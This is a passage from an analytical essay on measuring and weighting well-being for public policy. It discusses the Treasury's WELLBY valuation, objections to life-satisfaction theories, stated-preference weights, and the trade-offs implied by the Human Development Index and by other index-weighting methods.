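The UK Treasury has gone furthest in converting these answers into a common unit, the WELLBY, which is a one-point change in life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000.

Analysts first need to know how much a policy changes satisfaction. In the Green Book, the UK government explains that they look for statistical relationships between people's satisfaction and their circumstances, holding other things constant, rather than asking people how much a job or a park has improved their lives. In one set of UK estimates that HM Treasury uses as an example, becoming unemployed lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, in addition to the effect of the lost income. At £13,000 a point, that is a loss of £5,980 a year.

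The same method can be applied to the community centre. HM Treasury cites an estimate that going from "occasionally" to "hardly ever" lonely raises life satisfaction by about 0.7 points. If the centre did this for 300 residents for one year, the calculation would be

300 × 0.7 = 210 WELLBYs

210 × £13,000 = £2.73 million

The benefit would be £2.1 million with the low value and £3.36 million with the high value. The 300 residents are invented, and HM Treasury warns that the causal link between loneliness and satisfaction is unclear. If dissatisfied people tend to become lonely, reducing loneliness may raise satisfaction by less than 0.7 points.

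The low and high prices for a point of life satisfaction come from different calculations. The low one starts from the QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, a year of life multiplied by a score for health during that year. The government values one QALY at £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems report a life satisfaction of about 8, and HM Treasury assumes that a life no better than death would score 1. A year in good health is therefore worth seven points, so one point is worth £70,158 / 7 = £10,023.

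The high figure comes from a study that HM Treasury uses, in which satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, with a coefficient of 1.96 after conversion to a 0 to 10 scale. An extra pound therefore raises satisfaction by 1.96 divided by the person's income, so one point is worth the person's income divided by 1.96. At average earnings of £30,673, that is £15,649. HM Treasury rounds the high and low figures and takes their midpoint.

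Only the upper figure depends on how income and satisfaction are related. The lower one depends on what people said in surveys they would pay for better health, so the official monetary value of satisfaction is based partly on stated preferences.

Both calculations depend on choices that could easily have been different. The low figure assumes that people regard life as no better than death at a satisfaction of 1, but one small UK survey suggested a level of about 2, which would raise the figure to £11,693. For the high figure, HM Treasury had to convert the income study's coefficient from a 1-to-7 satisfaction scale to a 0-to-10 scale. It multiplied the coefficient by 11/7 because the scales have 11 and 7 possible answers. Multiplying by 10/6, which matches the ends of the scales, would lower the high figure to about £14,700.

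Using one price for everybody is also a value judgment. If the income formula were applied to each person separately, a point would be worth about £7,700 to someone earning £15,000 and about £30,600 to someone earning £60,000. HM Treasury rejects this approach on grounds of equity.

The official starting point is still £13,000. When an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June 2026 whether she planned to update the guidance, she cited the 2021 edition and announced no new value, according to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). Analysts have to adjust the figure for later prices and incomes. The centre's benefit would be about £3.34 million using the adjusted figure of £15,920, in 2024 prices, from the Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics.

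### What a score of 7 means

A single price assumes that a point is the same size for everyone. To see what this requires, write a person's reported score as

r = a + b × s

where s is how satisfied they really are on a scale common to everyone, a is how generous they are with high numbers, and b is how widely they spread their answers. Differences in a or b are the reason why one person's 7 may not mean the same as another's.

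WELLBYs measure changes, which removes part of the problem. If a project moves someone from s₁ to s₂, the reported change is b × (s₂ − s₁). The a cancels out, so generous scoring doesn't bias the result, but b remains. Suppose tenants avoid the ends of the scale and have a b of 0.5, while health workers have a b of 1. The tenants' gains would then count half as much as equal gains to health workers, even though nobody chose that weight.

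Researchers can estimate a and b by asking people rating questions whose true answer should be the same no matter who responds. The economists Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) did this in one of their surveys for *What Do People Want?*. They asked, for example, whether openly wanting a certain thing might make someone look bad. They treated differences between people in the average and spread of their answers as differences in scale use, and removed them. The same correction could help with life satisfaction, but only if people use numbers for their own lives much as they do for other questions.

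Changes in people's standards are harder to correct for. Suppose a family moves from a damp flat to a dry one, and reports a satisfaction of 6 both before the move and two years after it. They may have got used to the new flat and feel no better than before. They may feel better but give the same score because they now compare themselves with richer neighbours. Or they may have resigned themselves to the damp before the move, in which case the first 6 was not evidence that the old flat was good enough. Someone who believes in objective goods would say the move helped the family in all three cases, but the survey would show no gain.

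People don't adapt to every hardship, though. HM Treasury's evidence table shows that satisfaction stays lower for as long as unemployment lasts, and it lists the effect of mental health conditions as permanent. The Treasury had no evidence either way on loneliness and assumed that people don't adapt to it. An evaluator who relies on satisfaction scores therefore has to check for adaptation to each hardship separately, including illness, to which patients may adapt.

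### Could well-being simply be life satisfaction?

If well-being were simply a person's own verdict on their life, these problems would not matter to the basic idea, and better surveys would eventually solve them. Plant argues that this theory of well-being is wrong even with perfect measurement.

He first argues that the life satisfaction theory isn't new. To judge your life as a whole, you have to compare it with how you want it to go. The theory therefore looks to him like a version of desire theory that Parfit had already described, in which only desires about your life as a whole, or about a part of it seen as a whole, count towards your well-being.

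Plant calls his first objection whimsicality. Suppose you decided yesterday that all that matters is having studied some philosophy. You have studied some, so you judged that your life could not be going better. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England, and since you are not, you judge that your life could not be going worse. If your judgement determines your well-being, then your well-being has dropped from the maximum to the minimum, though only your opinion has changed.

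Defenders could say that real people are not like this. Plant answers that if the theory were true, they ought to be, because changing your mind would be a much easier way to get the best possible life than finding a better job. L. W. Sumner, the theory's leading proponent, requires people's judgments of their lives to be informed and free from manipulation. But an informed and independent person could still decide that their life is going well because Paris is the capital of France.

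A defender could also require the verdict to be sincere. Plant replies with the case of a gay man from a deeply religious family who can't shake the belief that his actions are wrong, although he wishes he could. On the sincere version of the theory, his life goes badly because of a belief he doesn't want. This is a strong case against treating people's deepest beliefs as the final authority. Still, requiring sincerity answers the complaint about easy routes, since most of us can't sincerely believe something just because it is convenient.

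Plant's other objection is that the theory excludes babies, many animals and some people with cognitive disabilities. They cannot judge their lives as a whole, so on this theory nothing can be good or bad for them. It implies that setting fire to a dog would hurt him without making him worse off. One response is to ask what the dog would say if he could judge his life, but an animal able to do that would be a different creature with a different point of view. Another response is to count happiness as well as satisfaction. That gives up the idea that individuals decide what is good for them, because happiness would then benefit even people who don't care about it.

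I think this second objection is harder for a policymaker to set aside, because many policies are for children. The Centre for Economic Performance notes that the WELLBY has lacked an equivalent for children, and its researcher Isaac Parkes has proposed one.

Plant objects only to treating life satisfaction as the ideal measure of well-being. He does not want governments to stop asking about it, and he thinks the answers probably capture something important, whatever well-being is. His argument raises some difficulty for Helliwell and colleagues, who describe well-being as the quality of life as we experience it. If experience is what matters, the argument suggests asking people how they feel, because satisfaction with life is only one feeling among many.

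### Several dimensions instead of one

Helliwell and colleagues were replying to Tyler VanderWeele and Byron Johnson, who argued in 2025 that no single outcome can capture well-being. VanderWeele and Johnson prefer the Composite Flourishing Index, which combines twelve questions in six areas: finances, health, happiness and life satisfaction, character, meaning, and close relationships.

The case for a composite is that a life can go well in one way and badly in another. Mitchell and Alexandrova point out that theories with a single good conflict with ordinary judgments. If only satisfied desires matter, a heroin addict's next fix is good for him. If only happiness matters, it is hard to explain why a long and frustrating project can be central to a good life. A composite can count several goods and show a council whether a low score comes from loneliness or debt.

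The editors' main objection is that someone has to choose the dimensions and their weights. Indonesia, Mexico and the Philippines rank highest among the 22 countries in the flourishing index, while the Nordic countries rank highest in the World Happiness Report. Helliwell and colleagues argue that Indonesia ranks well above Sweden because of the weights the index's creators chose, not because of how Indonesians and Swedes judge their own lives.

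Researchers have also not settled which dimensions of well-being to measure. In *Our Solution to Managing an Absurd 196 Dimensions of Well-Being*, the psychologist Todd Kashdan counts 196 that they have used. He and his colleagues asked 122 experts from 11 disciplines to vote on which ones belong in a definition of positive mental health. The experts chose 19, including life satisfaction and social connection, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists identify 19 core dimensions of positive mental health*. A vote relies less on any one researcher's judgment, but the voters were experts rather than the people whose lives the measure would describe.

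VanderWeele and Johnson reply that the ladder has a hidden weight of its own. They think it responds too strongly to income, which would explain why rich Nordic countries do so well. Helliwell and colleagues answer that income affects the ladder and the ordinary life satisfaction question to a similar degree. They add that the Nordic countries also do well on trust, freedom and having someone to count on.

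The first part of that answer is weak because both questions could give too much weight to income. It also relies on the two questions being comparable, which nobody had established with contemporary global data, according to *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025). The second part is better because it shows that income alone doesn't explain the Nordic scores, although it can't show that income has the right amount of influence.

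The deeper disagreement is about whether health and friendship cause well-being or are part of it. Helliwell and colleagues treat most of the items in these indices as causes, so they would use them to explain the score, with weights estimated from the data, rather than include them in it. On an objective list theory, friendship is itself part of well-being, so a measure without it is incomplete. More survey data wouldn't settle this, since both sides can agree that people with friends are more satisfied.

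The sides disagree less in practice than the rankings suggest. VanderWeele and his colleagues recommended a single question where a survey has room for only one. Ryff, Boylan and Kirsch rejected even this in *Disagreement about recommendations for measurement of well-being*, denying that one question is always better than none.

### Asking people to make trade-offs

A third approach takes the weights from people's stated preferences, which are what they say they would choose if they had to trade one thing against another. An evaluator can collect many such choices, work out how much people value each good, and use those values as weights in an index.

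Stated preferences can give quite different answers from life satisfaction data. HM Treasury describes a study for the water company Anglian Water that put a price on sewage flooding. For flooding inside the home, life satisfaction data implied a cost of £145,220 per property, while customers' stated preferences implied £101,500. For flooding outside the home, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. The satisfaction data came from people who had been flooded, whereas the preference survey asked customers about reducing a hypothetical risk.

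People who have lived through a flood presumably know more about it than people who imagine one. The UK government warns that stated preferences are often biased or inconsistent, and prefers evidence from what people do. But there is little such evidence for goods like friendship or freedom from worry.

Benjamin and colleagues have made the most ambitious attempt to fill that gap. They began with more than 2,000 "aspects" of well-being and focused on 126, from the quality of people's sleep to their trust in the courts. Between June and December 2022, they collected over a million choices from 3,358 people in the United States who did paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. Their main estimates use 574,282 choices from the 896 people who completed enough of the survey to cover all 126 aspects.

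Respondents first rated three aspects of their own lives over the past year, from 0 to 100. They then made six choices between pairs of those aspects. A respondent who had rated her financial security at 58 and her happiness at 70 might have to choose between raising her security to 60 and raising her happiness to 76. The researchers varied the changes at random between one and eight points, and about half the choices were between losses.

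Suppose she picks the two points of security over the six points of happiness. If M is the value she places on one more point, then 2 × M(security) > 6 × M(happiness), so a point of security is worth at least three times as much to her. If she later prefers six points of happiness to one point of security, it is worth at most six times as much. People are not perfectly consistent, so the researchers modelled the probability of each choice:

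Probability of choosing j over k = Φ[(ln Mⱼ − ln Mₖ + ln(Δⱼ / Δₖ)) / σ]

Here Δ is the size of the change offered, σ measures how erratic the person's choices are, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. If she values the two options equally, the probability is one half.

The researchers scaled the aspects' values so that their geometric average was 1. Most of the top aspects concerned family, financial security and health, with values typically 5 to 20 times the average. "Your children's health" came first, at about 67 times the average, counting only parents' answers. Life satisfaction was worth only about twice the average. Status and some virtues came near the bottom. Feeling generous, for example, was 107th out of 126.

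The ranking held up well when the researchers checked it. When they measured changes in standard deviations instead of points, to allow for aspects on which people's ratings vary more, the order barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.992). When they asked people directly how important each aspect was, the answers correlated with the estimates at 0.84, and at 0.93 when the question mentioned giving other things up. People may exaggerate how much they care about their children's health and play down how much they care about being richer than their neighbours, but a measure of which wishes look bad explained only 15 per cent of the variation between aspects.

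The exact figure of 67 is less reliable than the ranking. No choice offered more than eight points of one thing against one point of another, so nobody turned down 60 points of an average aspect for one point of their child's health. The number depends on the statistical model and on chains of comparisons through other aspects.

An index built from these values would multiply each change by its M and add up the results. A project that raised a child's health by one point would then outweigh a 30-point fall in the parent's life satisfaction, since 67 × 1 is more than 2 × 30. The values apply only to small changes, and a 30-point fall is too large for them, but the example shows how much such an index would differ from the WELLBY.

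Benjamin and colleagues think this shows a major limitation of relying on life satisfaction alone. Someone who favours the single question could reply that respondents were supposed to imagine each aspect changing while everything else stayed the same, which is hard to do with a child's health. If parents also imagined the relief and happiness that would follow, then the 67 includes some life satisfaction.

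The other reply is stronger. A child's health is good for the child. Parents may want it more than they want anything for themselves, but what they care about is not the same as how well their own lives are going. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that preference and well-being are different concepts, but expect the differences to be small in their surveys. That seems doubtful for children's health. A council that counted a child's recovery as a gain to the child, and again at 67 times the average as a gain to each parent, could count much of the same benefit twice.

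### One group, many sets of values

Benjamin and colleagues found large differences between individuals but very similar averages across demographic groups, which is the most important result for stakeholder disputes.

| Comparison | Clearest differences in average values |
| --- | --- |
| Women and men | Women put more value on not feeling anxious |
| Older and younger people | Older people put more value on physical health |
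| Levels of education | None that were significant |
| Levels of income | No systematic pattern |
| Black and other respondents | Black respondents put more value on not facing discrimination |
| Democrats and Republicans | Democrats put more value on the fair treatment of women, Republicans on others honouring their culture and traditions |
| Parents and non-parents | Parents put more value on several aspects of family life, such as their family's happiness |

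Individuals differed a lot even on the aspects where they agreed most. For standard questions such as happiness and life satisfaction, the estimated spread was a factor of between 1.84 and 2.59. About two thirds of people fall between the typical value divided by that factor and the typical value multiplied by it. Someone at the top of that range values the aspect between 3.4 and 6.7 times as much as someone at the bottom.

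The town's tenants gave living conditions an average weight of 0.3. If their weights vary as much as these respondents' do, some would give living conditions 0.15 and others 0.5. On the ordinary average, where the threshold is 0.4, the second group would want the clinic. "Tenants prefer the centre" would then describe an average that many tenants don't share. Inviting one tenant, one carer and one health worker to a meeting wouldn't solve this, because each would bring their own weights as well as their group's.

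The finding may not hold for Americans in general, because respondents were more likely to have a college degree and to be under 50, and less likely to be Black or Hispanic or to have a household income above $120,000. The main estimates also come from 896 people who answered hundreds of questions about trade-offs, which most people would not have the patience to do. The researchers highlighted a difference only where two groups' margins of uncertainty did not overlap, so they could have missed real differences, especially in small groups.

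Tenants and health workers are also not quite demographic groups in this sense, because what they share is a stake in the decision. The parents in the survey show that people's situations can shift what they value. So the study doesn't show that stakeholder groups have the same values on average, but it gives a council good reason to measure how much values vary within each group before treating the group as having one opinion.

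### A list of goods

All three approaches so far rely on what people say about themselves, although a composite also relies on its creators' choice of questions. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum think relying on people's own answers is risky when they have had to live with very little. Someone who has never had a chance to go to school may not miss it. She may rate her life highly and say she would give up little for an education, and a government that relied on her answers would conclude that she didn't need one.

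Sen proposes looking at people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat. Nussbaum goes further and lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation with others and play. She argues that governments should bring everyone up to a minimum level of each, which makes her view similar to the floors in the previous section.

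Benjamin and colleagues' data provide some evidence on the worry about adaptation, that people who have little of something stop wanting more of it. For many aspects of life, respondents who rated their own level lower put more value on improving it. But they were American internet users rating their own lives, and Sen and Nussbaum were concerned with far more severe deprivation.

The usual objection to a list is paternalism, which here means judging a person's well-being by weights other than their own. If the council's list includes health but not company, a tenant who gladly accepts worse health for more company on her street is counted as worse off, even though she got what she wanted.

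Defenders of capabilities reply that they want to give people options, not to make them live in a particular way. Nobody has to use the clinic. This is a good answer to the charge of bossiness, but the town can't afford both the clinic and the centre. If it builds the clinic, the tenant gains an option she values less than the one she loses.

Sen declined to fix one list for all purposes and preferred to leave the choice of capabilities and their weights to public discussion. This makes the list easier to defend, but it brings back the original problem, because people who have resigned themselves to a hardship may not raise it at a public meeting, just as they may not report it in a survey.

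### Choosing a measure without settling the theory

Haybron and the philosopher Valerie Tiberius argue that a government can make well-being policy before philosophers agree on what well-being is. They call their view pragmatic subjectivism. Even if some objective theory is true, they think respect for people should stop a government from imposing it. In their view, a well-being policy should promote what the people it is meant to help see as good for them, which might be pleasure for one person and achievement for another.

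Haybron and Tiberius mean people's values about their own lives, not every preference. A resident may want another cigarette without thinking that it makes her life go better. This restriction avoids some of the problems with the stated-preference index, because wishes unrelated to how a person's own life goes would not count. It doesn't help with babies, who have no such values, and it is only as good as the values people have been able to form, so the woman who never missed school is a problem here too.

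Pragmatic subjectivism is also hard for an evaluator to apply. If values vary as much within groups as Benjamin and colleagues found, tenants share no single set of values for the council to promote. The council would have to find out what individual tenants care about, and then decide what to do when they differ.

Mitchell and Alexandrova would stop searching for a single measure of well-being. They argue that "well-being" can legitimately mean different things in different contexts, and that no questionnaire is best in every respect. In their view, researchers should choose a measure that suits their purpose, explain the choice, and use interviews and fieldwork alongside statistics. They accept that life satisfaction is cheap and simple to measure, that the data are widely available, and that a science built on it alone would be better than none. But governments rarely have to choose between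 those two options, and Mitchell and Alexandrova think that relying on satisfaction alone would lose too much.

This seems right for research, where several groups can study different things at once. It is less helpful to a council with one budget. If the town judged the clinic by its effects on health and the centre by its effects on loneliness, each measure would suit its project, but the town would have no way to compare the two. Using both measures for both projects would give it another dashboard, and somebody would still have to set the weights.

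## Who should set the weights between goods?

Once the town has agreed to count both living conditions and life satisfaction, somebody still has to decide how much weight each gets. Decancq and Lugo describe eight ways in which the makers of well-being indices have set their weights. Each relies on somebody's judgment, though in some cases it isn't immediately obvious whose.

They present the choice as a dilemma. An analyst can derive weights from data on how people live, but the philosopher David Hume argued that nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is, so the data alone can't settle whether health matters more than company. Alternatively, the analyst can start from values, but then the weights must reflect particular people's values. People disagree about these, and Arrow's impossibility theorem limits how well any rule can merge their views, so some paternalism is unavoidable.

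In practice the two problems are more similar than they seem, because whoever chooses the rule that turns data into weights also makes a value judgment.

### Weights from the data

One rule gives a hardship less weight the more common it is, on the reasoning that going without something bothers people more when nearly everyone else has it. If most households own a refrigerator and few own a dryer, lacking a refrigerator counts for more than lacking a dryer. In one version, by the economists Desai and Shah, a hardship's weight is the share of people who do not suffer from it.

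This works well enough for dryers but badly for hardships that become widespread. Suppose a share p of residents have no doctor nearby. The weight on that hardship is 1 − p, so before any rescaling it adds p × (1 − p) to the town's average deprivation. That is 0.25 when half the residents have no doctor and 0.09 when nine in ten have none. If the analyst updates the weights each year, the town can seem to improve as its doctors' surgeries close. These weights depend on the analyst's guess about how deprived other people feel.

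Statistical weights usually come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the indicators that varies most from person to person. Analysts like it because indicators often move together and they want to avoid counting the same thing twice. But a good that is unrelated to the others gets a low weight. If loneliness is as common among the rich and healthy as among the poor and sick, company will hardly count, even though the other indicators miss it and even if no resident thinks it matters so little. The weights can also change whenever new data arrive, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. Decancq and Lugo quote the economist Andrea Brandolini's warning against "entrusting a mathematical algorithm with a fundamentally normative task".

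Another option is "most favourable" weights, which give each person whatever weights make their own score highest. Nobody can then complain that someone else's priorities made their life look bad. However, people may not care most about the goods they do best on. A tenant with excellent health and no friends would get a high score, based mostly on her health, and the council might send its help elsewhere, although she may want company most. Without further limits, all the weight goes to each person's best good. Analysts prevent this by setting a minimum weight for every good, so the results again depend partly on the analysts' own judgment.

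### Equal weights and the price of a year of life

Most of the indices in Decancq and Lugo's survey use equal weights or weights their makers chose. Some makers use equal weights because they believe the goods matter equally, and others because they don't know what else to do. Susan Mayer and Christopher Jencks, who studied ten hardships, wrote that they would have liked to weight these hardships by their importance to legislators and the public, but had no reliable basis for doing so.

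That is honest, but equal weights still aren't neutral, because the result depends on how the analyst divides up the list. If the town split "living conditions" into "housing" and "neighbourhood" and kept life satisfaction as the third good, living conditions would go from half of the total weight to two thirds, even though no one had argued that they matter more.

The best-known equal weights are those in the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index. According to Decancq and Lugo, the economist Martin Ravallion objected in 1997 that these weights put a remarkably low money value on an extra year of life in poor countries and a very high one in rich countries. He called the value judgments behind these trade-offs questionable and complained that nobody had made them explicit.

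In 2010, UNDP switched the Human Development Index (HDI) from an arithmetic average to a geometric one, partly to limit how much a gain in one good could offset a loss in another. The change made Ravallion's problem worse in most countries. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated that the new index valued an extra year of life expectancy at $0.51 per person in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. If Zimbabwe adopted a policy that raised annual income by 52 cents per person and cut life expectancy by a year, its HDI would rise. The value of a year was over 17,000 times as high in the richest country as in the poorest, while income was 460 times as high.

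UNDP still uses the geometric average, as UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain. Each good gets an index between 0 and 1, and the HDI is the cube root of their product:

Health index = (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20)

Income index = (ln income − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

HDI = (health index × education index × income index)^(1/3)

To find the price of a year, divide the rise in the HDI from a little more life expectancy by the rise from a little more income. Education cancels out, which leaves

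Price of a year = income × ln(income / 100) / (life expectancy − 20)

With an arithmetic average and the same limits, the price would be income × ln(750) / 65, or about 10 per cent of income in every country. The version used just before 2010 had slightly different limits but gave nearly the same percentage. Decancq and Lugo's prices for Belgium and Côte d'Ivoire under that version therefore seem to be about double what they should be, although the ratio between them is roughly right.

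The table applies both formulas to Benin, which is UNDP's worked example, and to Kuwait, using 2023 data from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025).

| | Benin | Kuwait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life expectancy (years) | 60.8 | 80.4 |
| Income per head | $3,806 | $56,612 |
| Price of a year, arithmetic average | $388 | $5,766 |
| Price of a year, geometric average (current) | $339 | $5,941 |
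| HDI points from one more year, arithmetic average | 0.0051 | 0.0051 |
| HDI points from one more year, geometric average (current) | 0.0042 | 0.0047 |

Under the HDI, a year of life is currently worth 17.5 times as much money in Kuwait as in Benin. In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010), Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, defended differences of this kind. He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, and that the gap shows only that extra income does little for capabilities in rich countries. Since societies may care about other things than capabilities, he thought it wrong to read the trade-offs as the value of anything.

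Ravallion (2010) replied reasonably in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* that UNDP could hardly call trade-offs irrelevant when it had changed the formula because it disliked the old ones. But Rodríguez was right about the source of most of the gap. An extra dollar adds nearly 16 times as much to Benin's HDI as to Kuwait's, and anyone who thinks money does more good in poor countries should expect a year of life to be worth fewer dollars there.

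The last row of the table is harder to defend. An extra year of life adds more to the HDI in Kuwait than in Benin, even though Kuwaitis already live almost 20 years longer. This difference comes from the geometric average, not from the value of a dollar. The geometric average multiplies health by income and schooling, and Kuwait has more of both. In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, Anand (2018) argues that valuing a year of life less in poorer and less educated countries goes against the whole idea of human development. He recommends returning to the arithmetic average, under which an extra year adds the same amount everywhere.

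Anand also disputes UNDP's reasons for the change. UNDP wrote in 2010 that changes in any of the three goods should not go unnoticed. But a zero on one good makes the geometric average zero, so a country with an income index of zero would get no credit for better health. Zimbabwe's income in 2010 was $176, close to the $163 that UNDP's scale counted as zero. Anand quotes Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabweans would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to reach the score of the next-lowest country.

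UNDP has since lowered the minimum to $100. If it had used that minimum in 2010 and changed nothing else, the price of a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been about seven times as high, though still under $4. The notorious 51 cents therefore depended heavily on where UNDP had set the minimum, which presumably nobody there thought of as a judgment about Zimbabwean lives. The maximum matters too, because income above $75,000 doesn't count. In Norway, Qatar and the seven other countries above that line in 2023, no amount of extra money can make up for any loss of life expectancy.

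Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic returns. The current formula gives schooling and length of life equal weights, but in Benin, where adults have had 3.2 years of school on average, it makes one more year of schooling worth about 3.4 times as much as one more year of life.

Ravallion suggested replacing the HDI with economist Satya Chakravarty's index, which gives each good diminishing returns before adding them up. According to *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings. People evidently have opinions about both trade-offs and rankings, and these are often firmer than their opinions about weights. This fits Decancq and Lugo's proposal to test any set of weights by whether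 the trade-offs it implies are reasonable.

UNDP's headline figures are hard to interpret without those trade-offs. The *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) reported that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. In Benin, a rise of 0.001 could come from about three more months of life expectancy or about $80 more income per head. A reader who values three months of life far more than $80 has to check the separate indicators to judge how good the rise is.

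### Asking experts or using prices

If one index maker's opinion seems arbitrary, a panel of experts might be better. Usually, each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the goods. For an index of active citizenship, researchers asked 27 sociologists, political scientists, policymakers and educationalists to do this and used the median answers. In another method, the Analytic Hierarchy Process, experts compare the goods two at a time, judging which matters more and by how much. An algorithm then converts their answers into weights.

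Decancq and Lugo worry about who gets onto the panel, and about imposing even a well-chosen panel's opinions on everyone else. A panel's answers can also be less informative than they seem. Shyamal Chowdhury and Lyn Squire asked development researchers around the world to rate each component of the HDI from zero to ten, and the average weights did not differ significantly from equal ones. This gives some support to UNDP's equal weights. But the average would also be close to equal if a third of the researchers cared mainly about health, a third about education and a third about income. And a researcher who gives health and income 8 each without knowing the scales and the formula has not agreed to any particular trade-off between income and years of life. Chowdhury and Squire describe equal weighting as convenient but "universally considered to be wrong".

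Price-based weights leave the judgment to buyers instead of a panel. Economists study how much money people give up for better health or more schooling, and use those amounts to set the weights. But what people pay depends on what they can afford, so a poor family that pays little for a safer street may want it just as badly as a rich one. Some goods, such as company, have no obvious price. James Foster and Amartya Sen object that prices are inappropriate for comparing well-being because nobody constructed them for that purpose. Prices still give some evidence of how much people value things, since they reflect real sacrifices, but the analyst would need to separate what people want from what they can pay.

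### Asking residents themselves

Another option is to ask the people whose lives the index describes. In 1985, Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley asked people which items every adult should be able to afford, and counted an item as a necessity if at least half of them chose it. Björn Halleröd later used the percentage itself as the weight. These weights measure how many people consider an item necessary, not how much it matters to them. If everyone calls shoes a necessity and half say the same about a yearly holiday, shoes get twice the weight, but going without them isn't necessarily twice as bad.

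Decancq and Lugo report that Karel Van den Bosch used Belgian data to check whether people call things necessities because they own them, and found that people could distinguish what they own from what is necessary reasonably well. The more lasting difficulty is that an average of everyone's answers still imposes weights on people who disagree with it.

The Better Life Index avoids averaging by letting each visitor to its website set their own weights. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched it in 2011. Visitors rate 11 topics, such as housing, health, safety and life satisfaction, from 0 to 5, and the site ranks countries accordingly. A topic's weight is its rating divided by the sum of all the ratings, so someone who gives health a 5 and every other topic a 1 puts a third of the total weight on health.

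This is a good way to let people see how much a ranking depends on priorities, but it gives users less control than it appears to. The OECD chose the topics, the indicators within each topic and the scales. Users also can't make one topic count more than five times as much as another unless they give the other a zero. In the American survey by Benjamin and colleagues, parents valued their children's health more than 30 times as much as their own life satisfaction, a ratio that a scale from 0 to 5 can't express.

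The ratings that visitors submit show which topics they rated highly and how much they differed. But these visitors are people who happened to find a website about well-being statistics and chose to share their answers, so they can't stand in for a country's population, and collecting more ratings this way doesn't fix that. The ratings also don't show what anyone would give up, because a visitor can give all 11 topics a 5, which produces the same weights as giving them all a 1. Some visitors may have moved the sliders just to see their own country go up. A government that wanted to use the results would still have to combine thousands of sets of weights into one.

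Satisfaction-based weights don't require people to think about weights at all. The analyst asks people how satisfied they are with life and how they are doing on each good, then estimates

Satisfaction = b₁ × s₁ + b₂ × s₂ + … + bₘ × sₘ + error

and uses the coefficients b as weights. The economist Erik Schokkaert recommends ignoring the error term, because a cheerful temperament should not cancel out the effects of, say, unemployment. The weights then come from people's own verdicts on their lives, so they inherit every doubt about what those verdicts mean. They also depend on technical decisions. When goods are closely correlated, the estimates are imprecise, and the analyst has to decide which variables are parts of well-being and which are just background. A survey in Flanders, the northern part of Belgium, shows how much such decisions can matter.

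### Nine sets of weights in one survey

Decancq, Van Ootegem and Verhofstadt (2011), in *What if we voted on the weights of a multidimensional well-being index?*, used a 2010 survey of 1,552 people. Respondents rated the importance of nine goods from 1 to 10, then rated how well they were doing on each on a seven-point scale. The researchers converted the second set of ratings to scores from 0 to 1 and computed nine sets of weights. Four came from regressions, two with life satisfaction as the outcome and two with people's ratings of their opportunities in life.

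The table shows the weights on three of the nine goods. The last column gives the results of a simulated vote.

| Weights | Health | Education | Personal relationships | Agreement with respondents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency-based | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.111 | 38% |
| Principal component | 0.108 | 0.087 | 0.076 | 34% |
| Most favourable | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.600 | 31% |
| Equal | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 24% |
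| The HDI's three goods only | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 32% |
| Life satisfaction | 0.071 | 0 | 0.211 | 38% |
| Life satisfaction, with controls | 0 | 0 | 0.234 | 35% |
| Opportunities | 0.162 | 0 | 0.096 | 40% |
| Opportunities, with controls | 0.131 | 0 | 0.108 | 38% |

Respondents rated health the most important of the nine goods, but its weight in the life satisfaction regression fell to zero once the researchers controlled for age, sex, nationality and personality. The researchers set a weight to zero whenever its coefficient was negative or not statistically significant, so this result does not mean that health was unimportant to respondents.

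The choice of weights also affects who would get help. Decancq and colleagues counted people as worst off if they scored below 60 per cent of the median, a cut-off that EU officials use for income. They found that 13.7 per cent of people were worst off under at least one of the nine sets of weights, but only 1.2 per cent were worst off under all nine. A policymaker could safely start with the 1.2 per cent, but whether the other 12.5 per cent count as worst off depends on the weights.

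Decancq and colleagues thought that in a democracy the people should decide, so they simulated a vote. For each of the 36 possible pairs of the nine goods, a set of weights scored a point with a respondent if it ranked the two goods as that person's importance ratings did. Average agreement ranged from 24 to 40 per cent across the sets of weights. The researchers take this as a measure of how paternalistic any common set of weights would be, and conclude that their results can't justify equal weights, which came last.

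However, the scoring rule was bound to put equal weights at a disadvantage. Equal weights rank every pair of goods as a tie, so they scored only when a respondent gave both goods exactly the same rating. Their 24 per cent score is the share of pairs that respondents rated as ties.

Respondents therefore ranked one good above the other in the remaining 76 per cent of pairs. Frequency-based weights contain no ties, so all of their 38 per cent agreement came from these pairs. When respondents had a preference, these weights matched it about half the time, no better than chance. Principal component weights, which also contain no ties, did worse than chance, at about 45 per cent.

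A different scoring rule could reverse the result. Suppose a set of weights earned half a point whenever either it or the respondent, but not both, ranked a pair as a tie. Equal weights would then score 62 per cent and frequency-based weights 50 per cent. That rule isn't neutral either, since it rewards a set of weights for producing ties. But because the result depends on the scoring rule, the last place of equal weights is weak evidence that people in Flanders would reject them.

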